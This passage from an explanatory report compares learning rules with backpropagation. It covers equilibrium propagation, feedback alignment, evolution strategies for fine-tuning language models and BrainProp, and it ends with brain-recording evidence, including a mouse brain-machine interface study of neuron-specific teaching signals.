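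The largest success so far for this family came in June 2026, when Kerjan, Høier and Scellier trained a ten-layer convolutional network on full-size ImageNet images (*Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*). They used a nudge towards the target and a nudge away from it. The network's top-5 error was 13.23%, against 12.20% for the same network trained by backpropagation. Earlier results with equilibrium propagation had used images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, about a fiftieth of the area.

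The network has eight convolutional and two fully connected layers. Their sizes imply about 63 million weights, if each convolution preserves the dimensions of the image. That is close to AlexNet's 60 million and about a thousandth as many as in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model mentioned earlier. With its error rate, the network would have won the ImageNet contest in 2012 but not in 2013. The local rule therefore nearly matches backpropagation on an old design, but nobody has yet shown that it can do so on a modern one.

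In October 2026, Lin and colleagues reported a fix for direct feedback alignment. They gave each section of a network a small helper network that learns to predict the final answer from that section's activity. The helper's derivatives replace the fixed random matrix, so the feedback varies with the image. The table compares both groups' results, with one guess per image.

| Rule | Network | Accuracy on ImageNet | Same network with backpropagation |
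|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium propagation | Ten-layer convolutional | 66.2% | 67.7% |
| Direct feedback alignment | ResNet-32 | 44.2% | 69.2% |
| With helper networks | ResNet-32 | 61.3% | 69.2% |
| Direct feedback alignment | ViT-Tiny, a small transformer | 0.7% | 73.6% |
| With helper networks | ViT-Tiny | 66.3% | 73.6% |

Fixed random feedback failed almost completely on the transformer, and learned feedback recovered most of the lost performance. But Lin and colleagues divided each network into three sections and still used backpropagation within each one. Computing a helper's derivatives also requires using the helper's own weights in reverse, so the method still needs some weight transport. When they used more and shorter sections on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, accuracy dropped. ResNet-32 scored 68.0% with backpropagation throughout, 55.4% with four sections and 50.5% with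 sixteen.

### What the ImageNet result still demands

Equilibrium propagation nearly matched backpropagation on ImageNet, but training took 18 days on one graphics processor, compared with 36 hours for backpropagation. It was slower largely because the network had to settle twice for every batch of images, in ten rounds each time. Using a single nudge of random sign cut the training time to ten days but raised the top-5 error to 14.02%. Kerjan and colleagues expect that better software would speed up both versions.

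A physical device could in principle settle by itself, but Kerjan and colleagues say it is unclear whether any hardware could implement this particular energy function efficiently. They also found that the energy was often higher after settling than before. The resting point can therefore be a saddle, where the energy curves down in some directions. A computer can calculate such a point, but a device that only moves toward lower energy would not stay there.

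A brain would face further difficulties. In the settled state ε₁ equals w₂ε₂, so the error still travels down through a copy of the forward weight. An electrical resistor provides this copy automatically because it conducts equally well in both directions, but a synapse does not. The network also shares weights across the image, as convolutional networks do, so its results do not cover the harder version of the 2018 test. Finally, the nudges are so small that a noisy neuron would have to average over many repetitions to detect them. At the strength used on ImageNet, β = 0.05, the hidden unit in the two-weight example would move only from 0.5 to about 0.515.

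Timing is a problem for any rule that sends errors down through layers. Bacvanski, Ziyin and Poggio (2025), in *Does Feedback Alignment Work at Biological Timescales?*, simulated networks in which activities and weights change continuously, with no separate phases for answering and learning. The networks learned as long as the error reached a synapse while the input it belonged to was still present. For an input that lasts a time T and an error that arrives a time D too late or too early, the useful part of the weight change is proportional to

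T − |D|

and is zero once the delay exceeds T. If an image lasts 100 milliseconds and the error comes 40 milliseconds late, 60% of the update pairs the error with the right image and the rest pairs it with the next one. On MNIST digits reduced to 7 by 7 pixels, accuracy fell to about 10%, the level of guessing, when the overlap disappeared.

Deeper networks tolerated less delay when errors passed from layer to layer, because the lags add up. Feedback sent directly to each layer avoids this. Synapses that keep a trace of recent activity could also compensate for some of the delay, though the simulations did not include such traces. The result largely removes the objection that feedback alignment needs separate phases, but the tasks were tiny because the simulations were slow, with some sets of runs taking more than 500 hours of computing.

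### Networks that form their own feedback pathways

Most of these rules start with a learning circuit that somebody designed, in which each forward neuron has, for example, a backward partner or a compartment reserved for feedback. Liao and colleagues at MIT ask how a brain could come to have such a circuit, since the brain "doesn't have an external designer or architect" (Liao, quoted in Michalowski, 2026, *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery*).

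Their model, which appeared in the journal *PNAS* in October 2026, has one stream of neurons carrying the input up and another carrying errors down. The streams can differ in size, and the connections between them start out random. Those cross-connections deliver teaching signals but never make a neuron fire. A set of forward weights W changes by

ΔW = η (U e) hᵀ − γ W

where h is the activity of the sending neurons, e is the activity of the error stream one layer up, U is the set of cross-connections that brings it over, and γ is a slow decay. The other three sets of connections, including those running the opposite way between the streams, follow rules of the same form.

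The two sets of cross-connections receive matching updates if they learn at the same rate, so the decay removes any difference between them, much as in Kolen and Pollack's method. Liao and colleagues prove this. If the downward path as a whole also comes to match the upward one, the weight change, apart from the decay, becomes

ΔW = −η U Uᵀ g

where g is the gradient. For a small step the loss then changes by −η |Uᵀg|², which is never positive. The network may stretch or shrink the gradient in some directions, but it doesn't go uphill. Liao and colleagues do not prove that the two paths will match, though in successful runs the mismatch usually decreased.

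In tests on seven small image sets, the model slightly beat backpropagation on six and trailed it by 0.05 points on the seventh. On CIFAR-10 it scored 51.9%, against 50.4% for backpropagation and 47.9% for feedback alignment. When only the forward weights could change, accuracy was about 40%, no better than for a linear model, so plasticity in the feedback pathways matters. Accuracy was highest when the downward stream had five to eight times as many weights as the upward one. Feedback connections also greatly outnumber forward ones in parts of the visual system.

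The comparison is little evidence about large networks. Lin and colleagues' ResNet-32 scored 92.2% on CIFAR-10 with backpropagation, so the MIT model matched backpropagation only in small networks that do badly on this task. Liao and colleagues also show a run with four hidden layers in which training broke down. In *The Self-Assembling Brain*, a commentary on the paper, Huh (2026) explains that small mismatches between the two paths compound as the error travels down, so the earliest layers get the worst signals. Huh adds that the downward stream ignores whether each forward unit is on or off, and that no experiment has yet directly found cortical connections that guide a neuron's learning without driving its activity.

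### Rules that do something else

Most of the rules described so far estimate the gradient of the network's loss or come close to it under stated conditions. The main exceptions are target propagation with exact inverses and predictive coding with a fixed output, but both still send information about the final error down through the network. Al Mubasher and Awad put rules without such a signal in separate classes, one for local plasticity and one for training each layer on its own objective.

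Forward-Forward, which Hinton proposed in 2022, has no backward pass. The network sees real examples, such as an image with its correct label attached, and false ones, such as the same image with a wrong label. Each layer tries to respond strongly to real examples and weakly to false ones. Its goodness is the sum of its squared activities, G = Σⱼ aⱼ², and it judges an example to be real with probability

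p = 1 / (1 + e^−(G − θ))

where θ is a threshold. With ReLU units, the weight from input i to unit j changes by

Δwⱼᵢ = 2η (1 − p) aⱼ xᵢ for a real example, and −2η p aⱼ xᵢ for a false one

Updating a connection therefore requires only the activities at its two ends and one number for the whole layer. No error passes between layers, and no neuron gets its own teaching signal, but the rule still follows the gradient of each layer's own loss. Hinton tested it on small images, and Lin and colleagues find that methods without a backward pass often perform noticeably worse than backpropagation.

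Training layers separately has worked better when each layer gets its own classifier. In *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet* (2019), Eugene Belilovsky, Michael Eickenberg and Edouard Oyallon trained a network one layer at a time, with a small temporary classifier on top of the newest layer. The resulting network beat AlexNet, which is strong evidence that a network can reach AlexNet's level without sending errors through its full depth. However, ordinary backpropagation still trained each layer through its classifier, so the method still needed gradients, though over a shorter path.

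Hebbian learning is a clearer alternative. In its basic form, it strengthens a connection when the neurons at both ends are active together. In *Hebbian Deep Learning without Feedback* (2023), Adrien Journé and colleagues made the neurons in each layer compete to respond, and the hidden layers learned without labels or error signals. After a linear classifier was trained on top using labels, the network reached 80.3% on CIFAR-10 but only 27.3% on ImageNet. Equilibrium propagation's 66.2% came from a different network, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is too large to attribute to network design alone.

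The local rules that come closest to backpropagation on ImageNet are those that estimate its gradient most accurately or compute exact gradients over short stretches. That counts against the idea that gradients are dispensable, but it isn't conclusive, because the tests favour rules that resemble backpropagation. Kerjan and colleagues, for example, first tuned the settings that equilibrium propagation shares with backpropagation, and only then those specific to equilibrium propagation. They could do so because the two rules become the same as β approaches zero, an advantage that rules based on other principles don't have.

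## Can rules that learn from a single overall score match backpropagation?

The local rules that came closest to backpropagation still gave each neuron its own error. A simpler kind of rule sends every connection the same number, a score for the whole network. In the worst case, calculated earlier, this is slower than gradient descent by a factor equal to the number of weights. Yet researchers have used such rules to fine-tune language models with billions of weights, training them further for a particular task.

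### Evolution strategies, step by step

The best-known rules of this kind are evolution strategies. One round of training has three steps:

1. Make N copies of the network and add a different random amount to every weight in every copy.
2. Run each copy on the task and record its score.
3. Average the random changes, weighting each by its copy's score, and move the original weights a little way along that average.

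If θ is the list of weights, εᵢ the random numbers for copy i, Rᵢ its score and α the step size, the update is

Δθ = (α/N) Σᵢ Rᵢ εᵢ

The copies have weights θ + σεᵢ, where σ sets the size of the changes. In the two-weight network from the first section, the score is the loss with its sign reversed. The weights start at 0.5 and 0.4, and the gradient of the score is (0.32, 0.40). Suppose σ is 0.1 and each of four copies happens to receive a different combination of signs.

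| Random numbers | Weights | Output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.30 | −0.245 |
| (+1, −1) | 0.6, 0.3 | 0.18 | −0.336 |
| (−1, +1) | 0.4, 0.5 | 0.20 | −0.320 |
| (−1, −1) | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.12 | −0.387 |

For the first weight, we add the scores of the copies in which it rose and subtract the scores of those in which it fell. Dividing the result by 4 and then by σ gives 0.315. The same calculation for the second weight gives 0.396. Both values are close to the true gradient, although the calculation used no derivatives.

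This works because, for small σ, a copy's score is approximately R(θ) + σ g·ε, where g is the gradient. When we multiply the score by ε and average over many copies, the first term disappears, and the second becomes σ times the random-nudge estimate described earlier, which equals the gradient on average. With larger σ, the average still gives an exact gradient, but of the expected score of a randomly perturbed network instead of R(θ). Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, point out that this expected score is smooth even when the score itself jumps, as it does when an answer is either right or wrong.

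Evolution strategies therefore follow gradients without neuron-specific errors. The name comes from an older method, which Ingo Rechenberg described in 1965, that compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better one. In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI applied the averaging version to Atari games and simulated control tasks, and it did about as well as reinforcement learning. The work was easy to divide among many machines because each could regenerate the others' perturbations from their random seeds and needed only their scores. But these networks had at most a few million weights, and the experimenters used a thousand or more copies.

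### Fine-tuning with thirty copies

Malladi, Gao and colleagues went further in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023), trying a single random perturbation per step in both directions. Their method, MeZO, regenerates the random numbers instead of storing them, so training takes no more memory than running the model. On a model with 13 billion weights, the best of three versions of MeZO for each task beat backpropagation or came within one percentage point of it on 7 of 11 tasks. On one of the others, it trailed by 14 points. MeZO took 20,000 steps, 32 times as many as the 625 for backpropagation, whereas the worst case would be billions of times as many.

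Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used evolution strategies to fine-tune all the weights of models with up to 8 billion weights, with only 30 copies per round. Their main test was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. They reported much higher accuracy than with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on two of the same models and found that GRPO did better. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found evolution strategies slightly better on a newer model.

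| Countdown accuracy | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3 4B, Hoy and colleagues | 78.6% | 74.5% |

On the Llama model, the two groups got nearly the same result from evolution strategies but very different results from GRPO, so much of their disagreement probably comes from how well each group ran GRPO. On the other tasks Abdi and Hoy tested, the two methods usually scored within about five points of each other.

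GRPO also starts with one score per answer, so these experiments compare learning from a score with and without a backward pass, rather than comparing a global score with detailed targets.

### Why so few copies are enough

The worst case assumes that the loss curves equally in every direction. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, work out what happens when it does not. They split each update into a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it, which is noise. In the simplest case, with scores rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the useful part has an average length of α. The noise has a length of about

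α √(d/N)

where d is the number of weights. With 7 billion weights and 30 copies, the noise is about 15,000 times as long as the useful part.

The noise does harm only where the score curves. It spreads evenly over all d directions, so the squared movement in each one averages α²/N. If the score bends downward with curvature qᵢ in direction i, the movement there costs ½qᵢα²/N. The expected gain from one update is then approximately

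α|g| − (α²/2N) Σᵢ qᵢ

The number of weights no longer appears in the formula. Once N is large enough to make the second term small, further copies hardly help. When Dailey and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on small Sudoku puzzles, the gain per update levelled off at about 30 copies.

Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that a small set of sharply curved directions dominates fine-tuning. *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model learned mathematical reasoning through changes to only 13 parameters. But the flatness of the other directions is partly an inference. Malladi and colleagues based their theory on it but said that measuring it directly in a large model would take too much computation.

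The flatness probably comes from pretraining, which used backpropagation. MeZO worked only when Malladi and colleagues worded each task as a prompt, which made the task resemble the text prediction the model had already learned.

In the Sudoku experiment, the network kept improving even though, after the early rounds, nearly every perturbed copy scored worse than the network it came from. This is possible because random perturbations in so many dimensions all have almost the same length, so curvature lowers every copy's score by about the same amount. The remaining differences still indicate which direction improves the score. Following only the best copy's perturbation, scaled down to the size of a normal update, also worked, but less well than averaging. Dailey and colleagues call the method a new paradigm, distinct from gradient descent, but in their equations all the expected gain comes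 from the part of the update that lies along the gradient.

*Hyper-ES* (2026) calls the direct method "ineffective and unstable" for large language models, because random perturbations are nearly at right angles to the best direction. The point about angles is correct, but the fine-tuning results show that the method can still be effective. A population of 30 is not a fixed minimum either. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces some failures of smaller populations to the rescaling of scores. With a population of two, rescaling always turns the scores into +1 and −1, however small the difference between them. Runs that had collapsed at that size worked without rescaling.

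### What the noise does to earlier learning

A direction that is flat for Countdown may still affect the model's other skills. In January 2026 Abdi and colleagues reported that a model trained on Countdown with evolution strategies gradually got worse at HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. HellaSwag accuracy fell by about 10% from its best level, and kept falling after Countdown accuracy stopped rising at around 200 rounds. It stayed stable with GRPO, which moved the weights only about a thousandth as far. The experiment tested one earlier skill in one model with 1.5 billion weights, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it usually is.

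Hoy and colleagues found milder forgetting. They trained a 4-billion-weight model on four tasks in turn, with 100 rounds for each. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies but rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, its score rose 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell 1.3 with GRPO. With 300 rounds per task, the model got clearly worse at the tasks it had learned first.

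They explain the drift as a random walk. In the flat directions, each update is pure noise, so after T rounds the weights should have moved a distance of about

α √(dT/N)

With their settings (α = 0.00075, N = 30 and about 4 billion weights), this comes to a distance of 87 after the first task and 173 after the fourth. The measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0. GRPO's weights had moved 1.8 by the end.

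By the same formula, reducing the drift to a tenth would require 100 times as many copies, or 3,000 instead of 30. Stopping early also reduces drift, as the 100-round runs show. Backpropagation largely avoids the problem because its updates contain far less movement unrelated to the task.

### Training a language model from random weights

Fine-tuning starts from weights found by backpropagation, so it can't show whether a global score is enough on its own. Sarkar and colleagues addressed this in November 2025 with EGGROLL, a way to run very large populations on ordinary graphics processors.

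Normally each copy needs its own full table of random numbers for every layer. EGGROLL builds the table from two short lists, a and b, by multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs then needs 2,000 random numbers per copy instead of a million. The processor can multiply the inputs by the original weights W for all the copies together, and add a cheap correction for each copy:

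(W + σabᵀ)x = Wx + σa(b·x)

Averaging over many copies removes the tight restriction on each individual perturbation. Sarkar and colleagues report that, for billion-weight models and large populations, training was about a hundred times faster than with ordinary evolution strategies. They also fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-weight model on Countdown to 35% accuracy, against 23% for GRPO with the same hardware and time. They chose a recurrent model whose low memory use lets many copies run at once, which favours their method.

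The test of training from scratch used a specially designed recurrent network with six layers and about 4.9 million weights, all whole numbers from −127 to 127. The network has no activation functions, and its only nonlinearity comes from clipping results to that range. It learned to predict text one character at a time, with populations from 2 to 1,048,576. The largest population reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer trained by backpropagation on the same amount of data per step.

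Bits per byte measures how poorly a model predicts each character, so lower is better. A model that assigned equal probability to all 256 possible values would score 8. At 3.40, the model typically assigned the correct character a probability of about 9.5%, compared with 8.4% at 3.58. Large language models score below 1 on similar text, which corresponds to a probability above 50%, so both networks in the comparison were very weak language models.

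The two networks in the comparison also differed in more than their learning rule. One was recurrent and the other a transformer, though both had six layers of the same width. The transformer was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, which usually works much less well for transformers than Adam, the usual choice. Training with the largest population took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as training the transformer. A fair test would train one network both ways, with a good optimiser and equal computing time, but the recurrent network's rounding and clipping make ordinary backpropagation unsuitable for it.

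EGGROLL trained a nonlinear network on text from random weights, using a global score instead of backpropagation. Larger populations worked better, and a population of two did much worse on the same data. However, EGGROLL did not beat backpropagation at training language models.

The largest run used about one copy for every five weights. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-weight model with 30 copies uses one for every 230 million weights. This fits the earlier point that random methods do better when a network needs only a small adjustment. At one copy for every five weights, the 7-billion-weight model would need 1.4 billion copies for each update. Nobody has measured how the requirement grows at that scale.

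### A reward plus feedback

A global score becomes much more useful if each neuron also receives a signal showing how much it contributed to the choice. *Attention-Gated Brain Propagation* (Pozzi, Bohté and Roelfsema, 2020) describes such a rule, called BrainProp. The network picks one output, such as "cat", and gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The activity of the chosen output predicts the reward. Every connection then receives the same reward prediction error, which is the actual reward minus the predicted one. In a brain, the chemical dopamine might carry this signal.

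Meanwhile, the chosen output sends activity back down the network through feedback connections. A connection then changes in proportion to

reward prediction error × feedback to the receiving neuron × slope of its response × activity of the sending neuron

In the two-weight network, suppose the output of 0.2 is chosen and the reward is 1, so the prediction error is 0.8. The feedback starts at 1 and reaches the hidden unit as 0.4, the weight of the connection. Multiplying the prediction error by this feedback gives 0.32, which is the hidden unit's error in backpropagation with its sign reversed. Backpropagation sends the 0.8 down through the weight, whereas BrainProp broadcasts the 0.8, sends down only the 0.4, and multiplies the two at the connection.

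This is why BrainProp makes the same changes that backpropagation would make for one output at a time. It learns less from each mistake than backpropagation does, because when a network wrongly answers "cat", the score does not indicate that the picture showed a dog. Pozzi and colleagues tested BrainProp on networks with eight hidden layers.

| Test | BrainProp accuracy | Backpropagation accuracy | Passes through the data, BrainProp | Passes, backpropagation |
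|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.88% | 88.48% | 105 | 97 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.58% | 63.39% | 218 | 101 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 47.50% | 47.35% | 328 | 101 |

Pozzi and colleagues summarise their rule as learning 1 to 3.5 times more slowly than backpropagation. One of their smaller networks, which did not share weights across the image, was slower than that. On CIFAR-100 it needed 229 passes, about five times as many as the 43 that backpropagation needed. Even this slowdown is far smaller than the worst case for learning from a score alone, which can be millions of times slower.

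BrainProp still has the weight transport problem. Pozzi and colleagues suggest that forward and feedback weights match between cortical columns, which are groups of hundreds of cells, rather than between single neurons. They also cite earlier work in which matching weights emerged during training. The rewards in these tests came immediately after each choice, so the results don't cover deep networks that receive a reward only after many actions.

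### Does a learner need neuron-specific errors?

EGGROLL's language model shows that a multilayer network can learn from a single overall score. The remaining question is how much computation and time this takes, and the answer is different for a brain. García Fernández and colleagues argue that the brain could use its own noise as the random perturbations. But a computer can test many copies of a network at once on the same problems, while an animal must try the variations one after another, in situations that never quite repeat. At one trial a second, 30 trials would take half a minute, but a population of 1,048,576 would take 12 days for a single update.

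Node perturbation, which varies the activity of neurons instead of the strengths of synapses, would need fewer trials. A global score is therefore a plausible way to adjust a circuit that already works, such as one that controls a familiar movement, but a much less plausible way to build a deep visual system from random connections within a childhood. How much is left to learn depends on how far evolution has already shaped the visual system's initial connections.

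BrainProp shows that a fast rule needs a signal specific to each neuron, but that this signal need not be an error. Its feedback signal is the same whether the choice is right or wrong, and only the broadcast reward determines whether connections strengthen or weaken. Finding a reward signal that reaches all neurons alike would therefore not show that a brain learns from a global score alone. An experimenter would also have to check whether feedback makes some neurons respond to that reward more strongly than others.

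## What do recordings from brains show about how they learn?

We need recordings to find out which learning rules brains use, because simulations can only show which rules would work in a brain. Most of the recordings that researchers have compared with neural networks come from animals and people who had already learned to see, so they show much more about what the visual system represents than about how it learned those representations.

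### Networks that predict the visual cortex

In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported that networks optimised to recognise objects could predict how neurons in the higher visual cortex of monkeys respond to pictures. Other groups have since found similar matches, and the Brain-Score benchmark ranks networks by how closely they match such recordings. Most of the high-scoring networks learned by backpropagation on ImageNet, as Leutenegger (2026) notes in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*.

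The method is a form of regression. A monkey looks at a set of pictures while electrodes record from its cortex, and the network processes the same pictures. For each electrode, researchers predict the response as a weighted sum of the activities aₖ in one layer of the network:

predicted response = Σₖ cₖ aₖ

Researchers fit the coefficients cₖ on some of the pictures and test the prediction on the rest. They need the test pictures because a layer with more units than pictures can usually fit any set of responses perfectly. They also correct for noise. If a neuron's responses vary so much that no model could correlate with them above 0.75, a measured correlation of 0.6 counts as 0.8.

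Artificial networks can predict recordings from the brain very well. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* reports noise-corrected correlations of 0.95 for V4, an intermediate visual area, and 0.88 for the inferior temporal cortex, a later area that responds to whole objects. The network's earlier layers were better at predicting V4 and its later layers at predicting the inferior temporal cortex, so the order of the layers roughly matches the order of the areas.

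Such a match compares two systems after they have learned. The two-weight network from the first section gives the right answer whenever its weights are positive and multiply to 1. One training run might end with weights of 0.8 and 1.25, and another with 2 and 0.5, so the hidden unit's activity is 0.8x in the first network and 2x in the second. If a neuron responds with 3x, the regression predicts its response perfectly from either hidden unit, with a coefficient of 3.75 for the first and 1.5 for the second. We therefore can't tell from the fit which rule found the weights, or even what the weights are.

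Large networks can differ more, but some learning rules should still be nearly impossible to tell apart this way. For example, equilibrium propagation makes almost the same weight changes as backpropagation when its nudge is small, so it should produce almost the same network.

The task a network is trained on also affects the match. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared networks trained on different tasks with neurons in V4 and V1, the first visual area of the cortex. In most of the networks, V4 matched a higher layer than V1 did. Both areas matched the same layer in an untrained network of the same design, and in networks trained to find edges, solve jigsaws or locate vanishing points. The design alone therefore doesn't explain why V4 usually matched a higher layer.

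A network's training goal can matter as much as its labels for how closely it resembles the brain. *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction as a model of the mammalian dorsal visual pathway* describes a network that learned to predict its next input from recent ones. The network captured the properties of visual neurons better than the other models tested, and its representations were the closest to those in mouse visual cortex. A close match to the brain can therefore result from a good choice of task or goal, and the learning rule may have contributed little.

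### Changing only the learning rule

A more direct test is to train one network design with several learning rules and compare each trained network with the same brains. Leutenegger did this with a small convolutional network and recordings from three people who viewed 720 pictures during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. The rules were backpropagation, feedback alignment, predictive coding and spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), which strengthens or weakens a synapse according to which of its two neurons fires first.

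Leutenegger scored the match with representational similarity analysis, which needs no fitted coefficients. For every pair of pictures, the method measures how differently the network responds to the two and how differently a brain area does. The score is the correlation between the two rankings of the pairs. The last row of the table gives the score from comparing each person with the average of the other two.

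| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Match with V1 | Match with an object-selective area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 75.0% | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| STDP | 57.4% | 0.027 | 0.004 |
| Predictive coding | 56.7% | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Feedback alignment | 38.8% | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| Untrained | 10.0% | 0.053 | −0.003 |
| Other people | | 0.051 | 0.018 |

In the object-selective area, training improved the score, but the trained networks did not differ detectably from one another. In V1, the untrained network scored higher than all of them, but this is less impressive than it looks because each picture's average brightness alone scored 0.054.

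Leutenegger's *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment Across Biologically Plausible Learning Rules* (2026) claimed in May that backpropagation reduced a network's resemblance to V1 far more than predictive coding or STDP did. In August, Leutenegger reported that this result came from a software fault that had left part of the predictive coding and STDP networks in training mode during the test. With the fault fixed, the V1 resemblance score fell by 0.040 under predictive coding and by 0.031 under backpropagation. The predictive coding network was also a poor test of that method, because its first layer had barely changed during training and its third layer had not changed at all.

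The untrained network's lead did not hold up either. In November, Leutenegger's *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention* (2026) traced it to whether the analysis removes each voxel's average response. If these averages are left in, the similarity between two pictures depends largely on how strongly each one drives V1 overall. Of 28 distinct ways to analyse the original recordings, 5 favoured the untrained network, 9 favoured backpropagation and 14 could not separate them. Fitted regression put backpropagation ahead of the untrained network and the three other rules in all five training runs. In a second set of recordings, from eight people, the trained network again beat the untrained one.

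This doesn't show that the brain learns by backpropagation, even approximately. The backpropagation network had learned its task much better than the others, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the learning rule from that of how much each network had learned. None of the networks was a good model of V1. Measures of brightness and local contrast, which involve no learning, predicted the voxels' responses better than any of them.

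Lin and colleagues, whose learned-feedback method was described earlier, avoided the first problem by comparing networks at equal accuracy. They trained recurrent networks on a decision task that monkeys had performed while researchers recorded from the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and choice. As accuracy rose, the networks' activity became more similar to the monkeys'. At high accuracy, networks trained with learned feedback were more similar to the monkeys than those trained by backpropagation through time. The result rests on three training runs and one set of recordings. Both methods also send each neuron its own error, so even a firm result would not help decide whether a brain needs such errors.

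### Watching learning as it happens

Recordings made while an animal learns are more informative. University of Utah Health's *New Study Uses Neural Networks to Reveal How Experience Shapes Learning* (2026) describes networks and mice learning to respond only when two stimuli differed in length. Both did better on the full task if they had started with a simpler one, and both made predictable mistakes after badly structured training. Their activity patterns also became similar. But many kinds of learner would benefit from starting with easy cases, so this match is only weak evidence about the learning rule.

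To tell the learning rules apart, an experimenter needs to know which changes would have improved the animal's performance. That is normally impossible, because nobody knows how one neuron among millions affects a movement or a choice. In a brain-computer interface, a computer reads the activity of chosen neurons and converts it into something the animal can see or use, so the experimenter decides how each of those neurons affects the outcome.

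*Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* (2022) used simulations to show how a brain-machine interface could reveal the brain's learning rule. A brain that sends errors back to its neurons must rely on an internal estimate of what each neuron does, and that estimate will not match the computer's settings exactly. The neurons' activity should then change in a direction biased towards the estimate. Learning from a global score involves no such estimate, so it shouldn't produce this bias. The bias was detectable in the simulations, including in networks trained with a version of backpropagation through time.

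### Opposite signals for neurons with opposite roles

A team led by Mark Harnett at MIT used such an interface to look for the teaching signals, and published the results in *Nature* in February 2026. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reports that the researchers linked a display to eight to ten neurons in a mouse's brain. To earn sugar water, the mouse had to make some of these neurons more active and the others less active. The mice learned to do this within a week.

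Francioni and colleagues described the experiment in a January 2025 preprint. Six mice each watched a striped pattern on a screen while a computer tracked two groups of four or five neurons. The neurons sat side by side in the retrosplenial cortex, near the back of the brain, and were assigned to the groups at random. The computer rotated the pattern according to the difference between the two groups' average activity, and the mouse got a reward if the pattern reached the horizontal within 28 seconds. The researchers calibrated the task so that the mouse's ordinary activity would succeed in about half of the trials. By the second week, the mice were succeeding in more than three quarters of them, mostly by quietening the neurons that turned the pattern the wrong way.

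With five neurons in each group, one extra unit of activity raises the difference by 0.2 in a helpful neuron and lowers it by 0.2 in a harmful one. These numbers are the gradient of the mouse's performance with respect to its neurons' activity. In most experiments on learning, researchers don't know this gradient.

Francioni and colleagues looked for teaching signals in the apical dendrites, the distant branches where feedback from other areas is thought to arrive. Activity there mostly rises and falls with activity near the cell body, so they measured what was left over. They fitted a straight line that predicted the size of each dendritic event from the matching event near the cell body, and took the difference:

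residual = dendritic signal − (m × cell-body signal + b)

Here m and b are the slope and intercept of the line. If the line predicts a dendritic signal of 1.0 and the microscope measures 1.3, the residual is +0.3, which means the dendrite has amplified the event.

A global score and a neuron-specific signal lead to different predictions for the moments when the pattern is turning towards the target.

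| While the error is falling | Helpful neurons | Harmful neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from a global score | Amplified | Amplified |
| Expected from a neuron-specific signal | Amplified | Weakened |
| Observed | Amplified | Weakened |

When the error was rising, both groups showed the reverse. All six mice had the same pattern.

The error falls when helpful neurons become more active, so the task alone could produce this result by making their dendrites more active at that moment. The residual guards against this by excluding the dendritic activity that the cell body predicts. The pattern also remained when the researchers repeated the analysis with only those neurons whose cell bodies were equally active while the error rose and while it fell.

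The researchers then interfered with these signals in another group of mice, using light to switch on inhibitory cells in the outermost layer of the cortex, which suppress the apical dendrites. The opposite signals disappeared, and the mice failed to learn the task. The researchers had set the target for these mice under the same light, so a general drop in activity should not have made it unreachable. But the light stayed on throughout the task and suppressed everything that reached those dendrites. The experiment therefore shows that the mice needed their apical dendrites to learn, but doesn't quite show that they needed these particular signals.

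The experiment directly supports one of the three claims set out at the start of the report, that brains use error signals specific to each neuron. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences quotes Harnett as calling it the first biological evidence of such learning in the cortex. But the analysis compared averages over two groups of neurons, so it shows that the signals depend on a neuron's role, but not that every neuron gets its own finely graded amount. Some neighbouring neurons that had no effect on the display also received the signals, if their activity tended to accompany that of the neurons in control. The signals were also faint. A classifier using the residuals from just before a trial ended could tell successes from failures 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

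The experiment also fits the claim that brains follow gradients, since the signals had the signs that gradient-based learning requires and predicted how the neurons' activity changed over the following days. However, the experiment did not measure synapses, and Francioni and colleagues leave open whether the signals change them or only affect what the neurons are doing at the time.

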